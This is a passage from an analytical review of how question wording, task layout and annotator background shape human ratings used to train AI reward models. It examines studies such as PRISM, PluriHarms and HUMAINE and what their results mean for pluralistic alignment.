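These experiments cover different parts of the path from a question to a trained model, but none of them covers the part about groups.

| Experiment | Effect on labels | Effect on a trained model | Whether the effect differs by group |
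|---|---|---|---|
| Kern and colleagues | Yes, from layout | Yes, clearest for offensive language | Not tested |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Yes, small, from wording | Yes, in a driving game | Not tested |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Probably, from format | Not tested | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, mainly from answer options | Not tested | Not tested |
| Subasic and colleagues | Small, from paraphrasing | Not tested | Not tested |

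Kern and colleagues collected annotators' demographic details and published them with the labels. They planned to study how annotators' characteristics interact with the layout, but no known analysis has yet done this with their data. Reiter and colleagues reanalysed the labels in 2026 without dividing the annotators into groups. They warn that using one instrument for everyone makes comparisons between groups safe only if the instrument affects all the groups equally, and they advise researchers to test this before interpreting a difference.

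Other work has measured the effects of task design and annotator background separately. In the 2022 forerunner to the tweet experiment, Beck and his colleagues found that labels depended on whether the questions appeared on the same screen and on the annotator's first language. But the layout may have affected the labels of native and second-language speakers equally.

In a much larger experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and they marked fewer as wrong than the other half did. People who liked AI and automation missed more errors than sceptics did, and people under 35 missed more than older people. The researchers tested whether the design changes affected one another,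 but not whether the extra typing discouraged some groups more than others. They could test this with their existing data, because they randomised the design and recorded participants' ages and attitudes to AI.

Studies of annotators' backgrounds, conversely, often don't account for the design of the task. *Who and What?* (2026) examines how labels vary with the characteristics of annotators and texts, but not with the annotation setup or the order of the items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), by four of the researchers behind the tweet experiment, presents a statistical framework that separates the influence of the item, the annotator and the context, but applies it to a different dataset.

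Even a reanalysis of the tweet experiment could detect only large differences between groups in the effect of layout. Suppose an analyst divides the annotators into two equal groups and compares two layouts, which leaves about 90 people in each combination of group and layout. If individuals' rates of applying a label have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is a guess, the layout effect would have to differ between the groups by about 12 points to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly twice the largest effect of layout on hate-speech labels in the whole sample. The analyst would easily detect an effect as large as the one in the carbon experiment, where the gap between Democrats and Republicans changed by 30 points, but would probably miss a difference of five points.

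## Inconsistent ratings in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets for similar items rated by the same person. They found that annotators often gave very different scores to these items, but that politics and background barely predicted who did this most. The latter finding is the best available evidence against a group difference in annotators' consistency. However, the analysis did not measure whether a wording raised or lowered each group's scores, so it does not test whether wording affects groups differently.

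### The search for similar items

PRISM records conversations in which up to four models answer a participant's opening prompt and the participant scores each answer. According to *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), participants score from 1 to 100 on a slider that doesn't show the number. Each rating is linked to a profile of the participant (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024), so researchers can compare one person's scores.

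In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of requests instead of answers. They asked 100 Americans to imagine that an AI assistant had helpfully answered each of 150 requests, and to score the harm from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and one about trafficking children marked the top.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. They kept pairs of texts whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's scores for the two texts differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

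### Repeated answers in PRISM

An appendix to the same paper gives an inconsistency rate for PRISM of about 55% at the same similarity cutoff, based on 43,933 pairs instead of 683. The paper does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the larger pool probably consists mostly of different models' answers to the same prompt, which participants were supposed to tell apart. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports 7,978 conversations with an average of 3.7 rated opening answers. Pairing the answers within each conversation gives roughly 40,000 pairs, close to the appendix's total. In a typical conversation, the highest and lowest scores were 52 points apart.

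(One detail fits less well. Only 26,582 of the appendix's pairs have a similarity of exactly 1, although identical prompts should all reach it. Rounding in the calculation could account for this.)

The main results also seem to include some figures from the larger pool. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, and that scores differed by 23.7 points on average. If only 20% of pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by at least 59 points on average to produce that mean. The exact repeats among those pairs differed by only 35 points. It is therefore doubtful that a typical annotator contradicts themselves more than half the time.

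The 20% figure has the same problem to a lesser degree. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 involved identical answers, and in only 44 of those did both answers come from the same model. Those 44 are real repeats, but the paper doesn't report how many other repeats received similar scores, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four types of response, each of which they think developers should treat differently.

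| Type of response | What it reflects | Suggested treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion about the item | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view formed while answering | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | A misunderstood task or careless reading | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | Train on it and represent disagreement | 1 |

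One participant typed "Hello" and scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they could not think of a preference that would produce such scores. Another participant gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem balanced or evasive, so the researchers called the scores a constructed preference. A third participant gave 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt, and the researchers attributed the 47 to careless reading.

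These labels are based on what the researchers found plausible, since nobody asked the participants what they were thinking. The researchers acknowledge this, and that others might sort borderline cases differently. Some of the swings in scores also have a simpler explanation. Participants scored answers alongside competing ones, so an ordinary greeting could have been the best reply on the screen one time and the worst the next. Someone who used the slider to rank the answers would then give the same greeting very different scores without being inconsistent.

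### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

The PluriHarms analysis is more relevant to wording. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests. They judged the two requests equivalent in meaning in three pairs and thought one was clearly more harmful in the other four. The 100 annotators supplied 673 comparisons, 281 of them on the equivalent pairs. In 16.7% of these, the annotator's scores for the two requests differed by more than 30 points.

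| "Equivalent" pair | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

The two requests in each of the three pairs are not quite equivalent. One Goldman Sachs request is about which degrees are common among senior executives, and the other is about where the chief executive studied. Both are so harmless that nearly everyone scored them close to zero, so the wording could make little difference to the scores. In the second pair, one request is about how a security researcher would look for weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other is for "detailed steps".

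The reactor requests differ more. The first is about raising reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms, and the second is about maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second is arguably more dangerous, because ignoring an alarm leaves the shutdown system working. But the first sounds more like sabotage, and annotators scored it 15 points higher on average. One annotator gave the first 100 and the second 0.

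The way PluriHarms was built gives another reason to doubt that annotators who scored similar requests differently were being inconsistent. For each of 5,692 starting requests, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions ranging from harmless to plainly harmful. They then selected 150 versions, with at most two from any starting request. Two closely similar requests were therefore probably versions of the same original, written to differ in harm, and an annotator who scored them differently may have been doing the task well. Anyone with the dataset could check this by looking up each version's intended harm level.

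Even if two requests were truly equivalent, some gaps between their scores would come from raters' ordinary inconsistency. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so there is no baseline for how often scores would differ by 30 points when the wording stays the same. The 16.7% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often wording had a large effect on these three pairs.

The overall inconsistency rate of 36% is a worse guide, because it includes the four pairs for which the researchers expected different scores. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons, the annotator had given the higher score to the request that the researchers considered more harmful. (This count uses the appendix's definition of a consistent answer, because the main text's definition doesn't fit the average scores.) Annotators scored the less harmful request more than 15 points higher in only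 31 of the 392 comparisons on those four pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single researcher judged which pairs were equivalent, that seven pairs are too few to generalise from, and that the 15- and 30-point cutoffs are conventions. They also accept that a large gap might reflect a real but unstable preference instead of a constructed one.

A follow-up survey asked 15 people to rate two reworded pairs of requests. Average scores shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was significant for one of them (p = .025). Two participants (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile. The reported average and standard deviation imply average shifts of about 26 points for one pair and 10 for the other. For two people to produce most of the 26-point shift, both would have had to move almost the full length of the scale.

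In both analyses, the wording changed in the request being judged, which a reward model would receive as input. One survey item instead varied the annotator's question, asking some people how much they "like" an answer and others how much they "prefer" it. This item is much closer to a test of the annotation instrument, but the reported results cover only the reworded requests.

### Consistent annotators and higher harm ratings

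Ghafouri and colleagues next measured each annotator's overall consistency in PluriHarms. Three language models sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each person and theme with at least five requests, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / expected variance of an equally large random set of that person's scores

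A ratio of 1 means someone's scores within a theme were as spread out as a random selection of their scores. Most annotators averaged below 1. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments, so it would not average out like random noise.

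The ratio may be measuring something other than consistency, because requests within a theme range from mild to severe and a person's scores should vary with them. Suppose a strict annotator gives 90 to all six requests about self-harm, while a lenient one gives 20 to the three mild requests and 90 to the three severe ones. Both may be applying a stable standard, but the lenient annotator has a much larger variance within the theme. Dividing by each person's overall variance corrects for people who use more of the scale, but not for where they draw the line between harmless and harmful. Some of the link between consistency and strictness could therefore come from the formula.

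Filtering out the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 17 of 150 requests (11.3%), although the headline figure is 18.6%. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per request and recorded whether most of them scored the request above 50. According to the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The headline figure seems to add these two separate comparisons together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

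That is still more than one request in ten, but it took removing half the annotators. The researchers also did not test the effect of removing a random half, which would have changed some close verdicts too. They did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

### Politics and background

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether an annotator's characteristics predicted the inconsistency ratio. Their PluriHarms model covered 97 people and included race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and psychological traits. None had a significant effect at the 5% level. Each step along the political scale changed the ratio by an estimated 0.015, with a standard error of 0.012. The largest estimate was for gender, with women's ratios 0.044 higher than men's, but this was still close to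 zero. The researchers report the same general pattern in PRISM.

These results are evidence against one kind of group difference, in which some groups hold weaker opinions about AI harms and therefore answer more erratically. The theme of the requests accounted for about half of the variation in how erratically people scored that the measured traits left unexplained, and stable differences between people accounted for only about a tenth.

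But the model predicts the spread of a person's scores, and two groups can have the same spread even when a change of wording moves their scores in opposite directions. In this invented example, the groups score two wordings of the same request.

| | Wording A | Wording B | Standard deviation of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70 | 50 | 10 |
| Group 2 | 50 | 70 | 10 |

Both groups are equally inconsistent, so group membership would not predict the ratio. But group 1 looks 20 points stricter than group 2 under wording A and 20 points more lenient under wording B.

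Groups can be equally inconsistent and still give different scores. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that more liberal annotators gave somewhat lower harm scores, although politics did not predict how inconsistent annotators were. In the wording analysis, the average scores for the app requests were only one point apart, but 22% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart, so large shifts in both directions must have cancelled out. The published results don't show whether these shifts were random or whether particular groups moved in particular directions.

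In the carbon experiment, Republicans reacted strongly to a label and Democrats hardly at all. The null result would be stronger evidence against this pattern, because a group that reacts more should also have more widely spread scores. But most requests within a PluriHarms theme are for different things, so differences in wording probably contributed little to the spread.

A more direct test, which existing data allow, would subtract each person's score for one wording from their score for the other and compare the average difference between groups. Across the seven pairs, these differences had a standard deviation of roughly 27 points, so with about 90 people split into two equal groups, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point gap between the group averages. It would detect an effect as large as the one in the invented example but would probably miss a moderate one.

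### Noise and inattention

One objection is that inconsistencies are small errors that average out across many annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that some are systematic, but their pairs give mixed support. Averaging removed nearly all of the difference between the app requests but left a 15-point difference between the reactor requests, which may not have been equivalent anyway. Their other evidence of a systematic bias is the link between consistency and strictness, but that link depends on the questionable ratio.

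Another objection is that people were not paying attention. The researchers answer that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and judged clear cases sensibly. This is true of the PluriHarms sample as a whole. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who had failed at least one of three checks, and the rest gave average scores of 92 to plainly harmful requests and 7 to plainly harmless ones. But even attentive annotators can briefly lose concentration during 150 ratings. A score of 0 for disabling a reactor's automatic shutdown looks more like a mistake with the slider than a response to the wording.

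Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items and rewording others during data collection, which would help to separate these explanations.

### Asking the same people again

Studies designed to repeat questions measure ordinary inconsistency better. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six choices twice in every session and analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed all attention checks. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved several trade-offs.

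Some of these changes were systematic. Some participants considered fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on, which suggests that they had simplified how they decided. Instability also affected trained models, whose error rates were 5–16% higher for the least stable participants than for stable ones.

Choices between AI answers may be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers that did or did not use their personal information, then repeated some of the comparisons three days later. They favoured the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The 59% is based on only 29 comparisons, so it is consistent with choosing at random.

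Some judgments are more stable. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people's ratings of the similarity between two answers were highly stable when they rated the pair again after a delay, with the order reversed. Judging similarity probably involves values less than judging harm does. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded features such as length. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even in other conversations. PRISM scores therefore contain real preferences as well as noise.

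People's general views about AI seem more stable than their individual ratings, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 PRISM participants reread the instructions for an ideal AI that they had written about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. But agreeing with an old answer is easier than giving the same answer again. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, researchers secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and the participants missed 91% of the swaps. If people readily accept a choice they never made, their agreement with an old statement is weak evidence that they would write it again.

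Repeating a question can also fail to reveal influences that are present both times. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress or fatigue may change what annotators reward. This would be another form of hidden context. Its effects would tend to cancel out if they were random, but not if many annotators worked under the same strain and it shifted their ratings in the same direction.

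Differences in rater state could produce a false group difference even when the wording stays the same. Suppose annotators everywhere choose answer A 70% of the time when rested and 50% when exhausted. If workers in one country are exhausted for half their judgments and workers in another are always rested, the first group will choose A 60% of the time and the second 70%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested this hypothesis. They note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation, with much less from people who compare AI answers.

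## Group differences in ratings of AI answers and what else could explain them

Exhaustion, as well as values, could make groups rate AI answers differently. Groups may also understand the question differently, use the answer scale differently or, on some platforms, judge different conversations. Several large studies report differences between groups of annotators, but most of them asked everyone the same question, so they don't show how much of the difference depends on that question.

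### Ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness

In the most relevant of these studies, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five AI answers to prompts related to gender. The researchers generated the answers with a small model that lacked safety filters, and sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" to rate whether each answer was toxic, stereotypically biased, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful, which gave 27,375 ratings. The researchers also trained models on each group's ratings.

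According to the abstract, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, conservative participants rated them 27.9% higher on emotional awareness than liberal participants did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. (The 27.9% is actually the figure for sensitivity; the figure for emotional awareness is 27.1%.) These percentages are differences in the odds of giving a higher rating, so they don't mean that men's ratings were 18% lower. To estimate the odds, the researchers merged the five possible answers into "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" and adjusted for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity.

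| Odds of a higher rating | Toxic | Biased | Emotionally aware | Sensitive | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Conservatives compared with liberals | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Black compared with White participants | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.58 | 1.11 |

(A ratio of 1 means no difference. In this table, only differences of more than 15% are statistically significant.)

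If 50% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, a ratio of 0.82 would mean that about 45% of men did. If 50% of White participants called an answer emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would. These differences are moderate, and people within each group also disagreed a lot. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group the researchers checked.

Some of the differences could be due to chance. Across all characteristics and criteria, seven of the 70 comparisons were significant, and we would expect three or four by chance alone. Chance is an unlikely explanation for four of the seven, which have p-values of about .001 or less. But one of those four is hard to explain by a difference in values. People aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds of rating answers as more helpful than people under 31 did, yet neither people in their forties nor those over 60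 differed significantly from the youngest group.

### Different readings of the same criterion

Participants read a definition of emotional awareness as the ability to "correctly identify and consider the user's emotions". In one example from the study, a user asks angrily about a man who killed a little girl, and the model replies with a violent revenge fantasy. One annotator could call this reply emotionally aware because it picks up on the user's anger. Another could disagree because they think considering someone's emotions means calming them down. The two might still agree about whether the reply was good.

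This kind of ambiguity may have been common, because participants also called 20.8% of the emotionally aware answers toxic. If conservative or Black participants more often read the definition in the first way, they would give higher ratings without valuing anything different. Everyone surveyed in a given language saw the same definition, so the data can't rule this out. Tests of measurement invariance usually need several questions about the same quality, and participants answered only one per criterion.

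Ali and colleagues connect the higher ratings from Black participants to earlier research suggesting that Black Americans pay closer attention to emotional nuance in AI conversations. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why their ratings were higher rather than lower. Someone who pays close attention to emotions would also notice when an answer handles them badly, and would rate it lower.

Translation adds another uncertainty. German participants read machine translations that a native speaker had checked for equivalent meaning. In one exchange, the user asks why women are "such a pain in the ass", and the model repeats the phrase while disagreeing. The German version uses "Nervensäge", a fairly mild word for a nuisance, so both the prompt and the answer are ruder in English.

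Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any criterion. This is mildly reassuring, but a translation effect and a real difference between the countries could have cancelled each other out. The researchers assigned the survey language based on participants' Prolific profiles, so nearly everyone in a country presumably read the same language, and the effects of country and language can't be separated.

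Wording also affects how people are sorted into groups. The researchers used one scale from liberal to conservative for participants in both countries, though they acknowledge that ideology differs between the two. In Germany, "liberal" often refers to free-market politics instead of the left, so a German and an American who both chose "liberal" may hold different political views.

### Habits of agreeing

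Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and some favour the ends of a scale or its middle. Ali and colleagues cite 2010 survey research by Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert, which found that the format of a scale affects both the tendency to agree and the tendency to choose extreme answers. If one of these habits is stronger in one group than in another, the groups will give different ratings even when they have the same opinion of an answer.

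The results allow a partial check on whether a general habit of agreeing or disagreeing explains the group differences, because agreeing meant praising the answer on three criteria and criticizing it on the other two. Black and conservative participants gave significantly higher ratings only for emotional awareness and sensitivity, and men gave significantly lower ratings only for toxicity and bias. A general habit would shift ratings in the same direction on all five criteria, so it would not produce either pattern.

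However, this check uses the toxicity and bias ratings as what test designers call anchors, which means it assumes those questions work the same way in each group. If Black participants agreed more readily in general but also found the answers less toxic, the two tendencies could cancel out on toxicity and add up on emotional awareness. People may also default to agreeing mainly when a criterion is vague, and "sensitive" is arguably vaguer than "toxic".

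The researchers also screened out people who gave the same rating on all five criteria, which would have caught the most obvious cases of people agreeing out of habit. This screening, attention checks and a minimum completion time together removed about a quarter of recruits. If they removed more people from some groups than others, that could have changed the differences between the groups.

Extreme answering is easier to deal with. Once the researchers merged "agree" with "strongly agree", a preference for the ends of the scale could no longer affect the comparison between groups, although a preference for "neutral" still could. Extreme answering could still affect the models, because they learned from the full five-point ratings.

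### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to fine-tune seven small language models on each group's ratings, with the higher-rated answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, score what the new models wrote. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher out of 100 on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and those trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 3.5 points lower than training on men's. (The paper's introduction gives these differences as 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 points.)

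Models trained on ratings from the groups that gave higher scores for emotional awareness scored lower on it themselves. Higher ratings don't necessarily change what a model learns. If everyone in a group rated every answer one point higher, mostly the same answers would still rank above the others, and the training pairs would barely change. The differences between the models must come from something else, such as which answers each group preferred, how consistently it preferred them, or how many answers tied near the top of the scale.

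The differences may also come from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which applied a single standard of emotional awareness to all the models. That standard may be closer to how liberal and White participants understood the term. A model that learned from Black participants could score lower by this standard but higher by those participants' own. The researchers checked the judge against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but they did not ask members of each group to rate the finished models.

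The results were similar across the seven models, but the models apparently all learned from the same sets of ratings. Their agreement therefore suggests that another model trained on those ratings would show the same difference, not that ratings from other people would. The study had 138 Black participants, who together gave 690 ratings for emotional awareness, and the researchers matched the groups by number of ratings. Training models on two random samples of White participants would have been a useful comparison. If those models had also differed by four or five points, the gap between Black and White participants would be little evidence of a real group difference.

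Processing the same ratings differently had at least as large an effect as changing the group. Compared with no fine-tuning, training on everyone's individual ratings lowered toxicity by 24.2 points, training on majority verdicts by 15.8, and training only on unanimous verdicts by 3.9. The amount of data probably explains part of this difference, since each answer had about three ratings but only one majority verdict. It can't explain all of it, because averaging the ratings also leaves one label per answer, and that lowered toxicity by 22.9 points.

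The researchers also report that a five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than a binary one (24.2 points against 19.8). But they created the binary ratings from the five-point ratings by dropping the neutral answers and merging the rest into "agree" and "disagree". They made a three-point scale in a similar way. The result therefore shows what a developer loses by simplifying five-point ratings after collecting them, not how people would answer if the form offered only two options. Ali and colleagues recommend that future studies collect ratings on each scale directly.

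The finding that models reflect who rated their training data is plausible and useful. The researchers also attribute the differences in ratings to groups that "differ fundamentally in how they evaluate harm and emotional quality", but the data don't establish this. Every group was asked the same questions with the same wording, so differences in how the groups judge answers can't be separated from differences in how they interpret the questions.

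### Annotators' own views and the average American's

Changing the question can reverse the difference between two groups. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 Americans pairs of online comments that were nearly identical but mentioned different groups, such as Muslims and Lutherans. They recruited half the annotators through Prolific and half through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another marketplace for small paid tasks. For each of 20 pairs, annotators said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. They then predicted how "the average American" would answer.

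One of the four possible answers was that deleting only one comment would be unfair, and the other three allowed the moderator to treat the comments differently. The researchers combined those three into "not unfair" and compared the odds of choosing it.

| Odds of answering "not unfair" | Own view | Average American's view |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over, compared with under 38 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
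| LGBTQ+, compared with others | 0.94 (not significant) | 1.25 |
| Independents, compared with Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Republicans, compared with Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.13 |
| High school, compared with a degree | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Older annotators were more likely than younger ones to say that the comments deserved equal treatment, but less likely to predict that the average American would say so. The paper's text reverses this age difference, which contradicts the odds it reports. In the Mechanical Turk responses, about 44% of annotators' own answers and 37% of their predictions were "not unfair". At those rates, older annotators would choose "not unfair" about four percentage points less often than younger ones for themselves, and about six points more often for the average American.

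The researchers treated each person's 20 answers as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. By a rough calculation, the reversal by age would hold even if the true standard errors were twice as large. For LGBTQ+ annotators, only the predictions provide good evidence of a difference.

These are two different questions, so the reversal is not a framing effect. Someone can consistently believe that two comments deserve equal treatment and that most of the country disagrees. The reversal probably occurs because groups differ in how typical they think their views are. Annotators over 67 gave the same answer to both questions 90% of the time, compared with 73% for LGBTQ+ annotators.

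However, a model trained on the answers receives only the labels, so it would learn opposite age differences depending on which question the developer asked. This risk is realistic because Lerner and colleagues trained classifiers on their data combined with an older dataset. Most of the older labels were predictions about the average American, so the classifiers learned what people think others consider fair.

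The classifiers also did not learn a distinct view from each group. Classifiers trained on Republicans' and Democrats' labels predicted Republicans' answers with almost the same accuracy (58.9% and 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%). The classifier trained on labels from annotators under 38 predicted older annotators' labels better than the one trained on older annotators' labels did (62.9% against 59.1%). Kern and colleagues found something similar with page layouts, where classifiers were no better at predicting labels collected with the layout they were trained on. In both cases, the differences in the training data still affected the models.

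Lerner and colleagues face the same difficulty as Ali and colleagues within each question, because everyone read the same words. About 8.5% of annotators said that every pair deserved equal treatment, and many of them explained that they opposed all moderation. The study counted their views on free speech as judgments about fairness between groups.

The form may also have contributed to the education difference. After a trial run, the researchers simplified the answer options because they believed workers found them confusing. If some people were still confused and picked the first option, they would have chosen "unfair". Annotators without a degree chose "unfair" more often. That could be a real difference in opinion, but the researchers did not compare the old and new options by group, so confusion remains a possible explanation.

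### Age and the ranking of chatbots

Comparisons between whole chatbots also vary by group, and most by age. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, an evaluation in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models, and then picked the better one or declared a tie. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, made by the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. The same age groups in Britain ranked it second and tenth.

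Some movement in the ranks is inevitable because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. But the researchers recruited similar numbers for each group, so chance should have moved the ranks about as much for politics and ethnicity as for age. The ranks moved more by age, and that extra movement is probably real.

It is less clear that age changes what people want from an AI, because participants chose their own topics. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about technology, the rankings would differ by age even if everyone judged each topic the same way. The researchers later had a language model classify every conversation by topic, which makes it possible to compare age groups within a topic and see how much of the difference remains.

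Age groups also used the answer options differently. People aged 18 to 34 declared a tie for the overall winner 9.7% of the time, and those aged 55 and over did so 12.5% of the time. For how well the models performed the task, ties rose from 32% to 39%, while for communication style they stayed between 17% and 20% at all ages. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell models apart on usefulness, but older people may also be more willing to call two answers equally good. The statistical model can't distinguish between these explanations because it estimates one tendency to tie for each criterion and applies it to all ages. More ties would pull an age group's scores closer together without reversing their order, so they can't alone explain why a model falls from first to fifth.

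The share of ties depended far more on the criterion than on age. Across all participants, 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% for the overall winner. The same people judged the same conversations, so this difference must come from what the researchers asked. But everyone answered the same questions, so HUMAINE can't show whether different wording would have changed the gap between young and old.

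### Opposite tastes on different platforms

Comparing existing datasets makes the problem harder, because both the raters and the way they are asked differ between datasets. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for features that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones in seven datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired answers. This type of neural network breaks text representations down into a small number of features. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and the researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, after adjusting for length.

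Some features helped an answer on one platform and hurt it on another. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena users strongly favoured an informal tone, but PRISM participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on Arena, while complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF.

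Comparing Arena with HH-RLHF cannot show whether Arena's users care less about safety than HH-RLHF's annotators, because the people, the prompts, the answers and how preferences were collected all differ, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Some of the HH-RLHF comparisons explicitly asked about harmlessness, while Arena's visitors vote for the better answer to a prompt they wrote themselves. Someone who has just made a risky request on Arena presumably wants it answered, but the same person might reject that answer if a form asked which reply was less harmful. Reddit data differs in the same four ways, and its preferences come from votes on comments, with no annotation question.

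Two datasets may not be comparable even if participants received the same instruction. Participants in both PRISM and Community Alignment were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from many models and differed mainly in style and in whether the model engaged with the topic. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, so the answers differed more in content. Participants could only express preferences about the differences they saw, so the same person might seem to care about tone in one project and politics in the other.

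In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, apparently because annotators were rejecting irrelevant answers. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had little to do with what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to score environmental advice lower, even for users who want it.

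## What wording effects mean for pluralistic alignment

Developers who worry that a single reward model will ignore some users can try to represent several viewpoints instead of an average one. This makes wording effects more important, because a method that preserves differences between groups will also preserve false ones. The amount of harm depends on what the method takes from the data.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) describes three forms of pluralism, in which a model presents the range of reasonable answers, answers from a chosen viewpoint, or gives each answer as often as a particular population would. Wording affects these three forms differently, as the airline-ticket choices in Study 2 of the carbon experiment show. Republicans chose the more expensive ticket 58% of the time when the charge was called an "offset" and 26% when it was called a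 "tax", while Democrats chose it 64% and 62% of the time, respectively.

### Presenting the range of reasonable answers

Sorensen and colleagues call the first form Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a sizeable share of the population would agree with it. To find these answers, developers could survey people, group similar responses, and keep those that reach a minimum level of support.

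Suppose the minimum within each party is 20%. Both tickets pass in every party whichever word the survey uses, so the model would present both. If the minimum were 30%, the costlier ticket would drop out of the range of Republican views when the survey used the word "tax". Wording therefore matters mainly for views close to the minimum, which will often be minority views.

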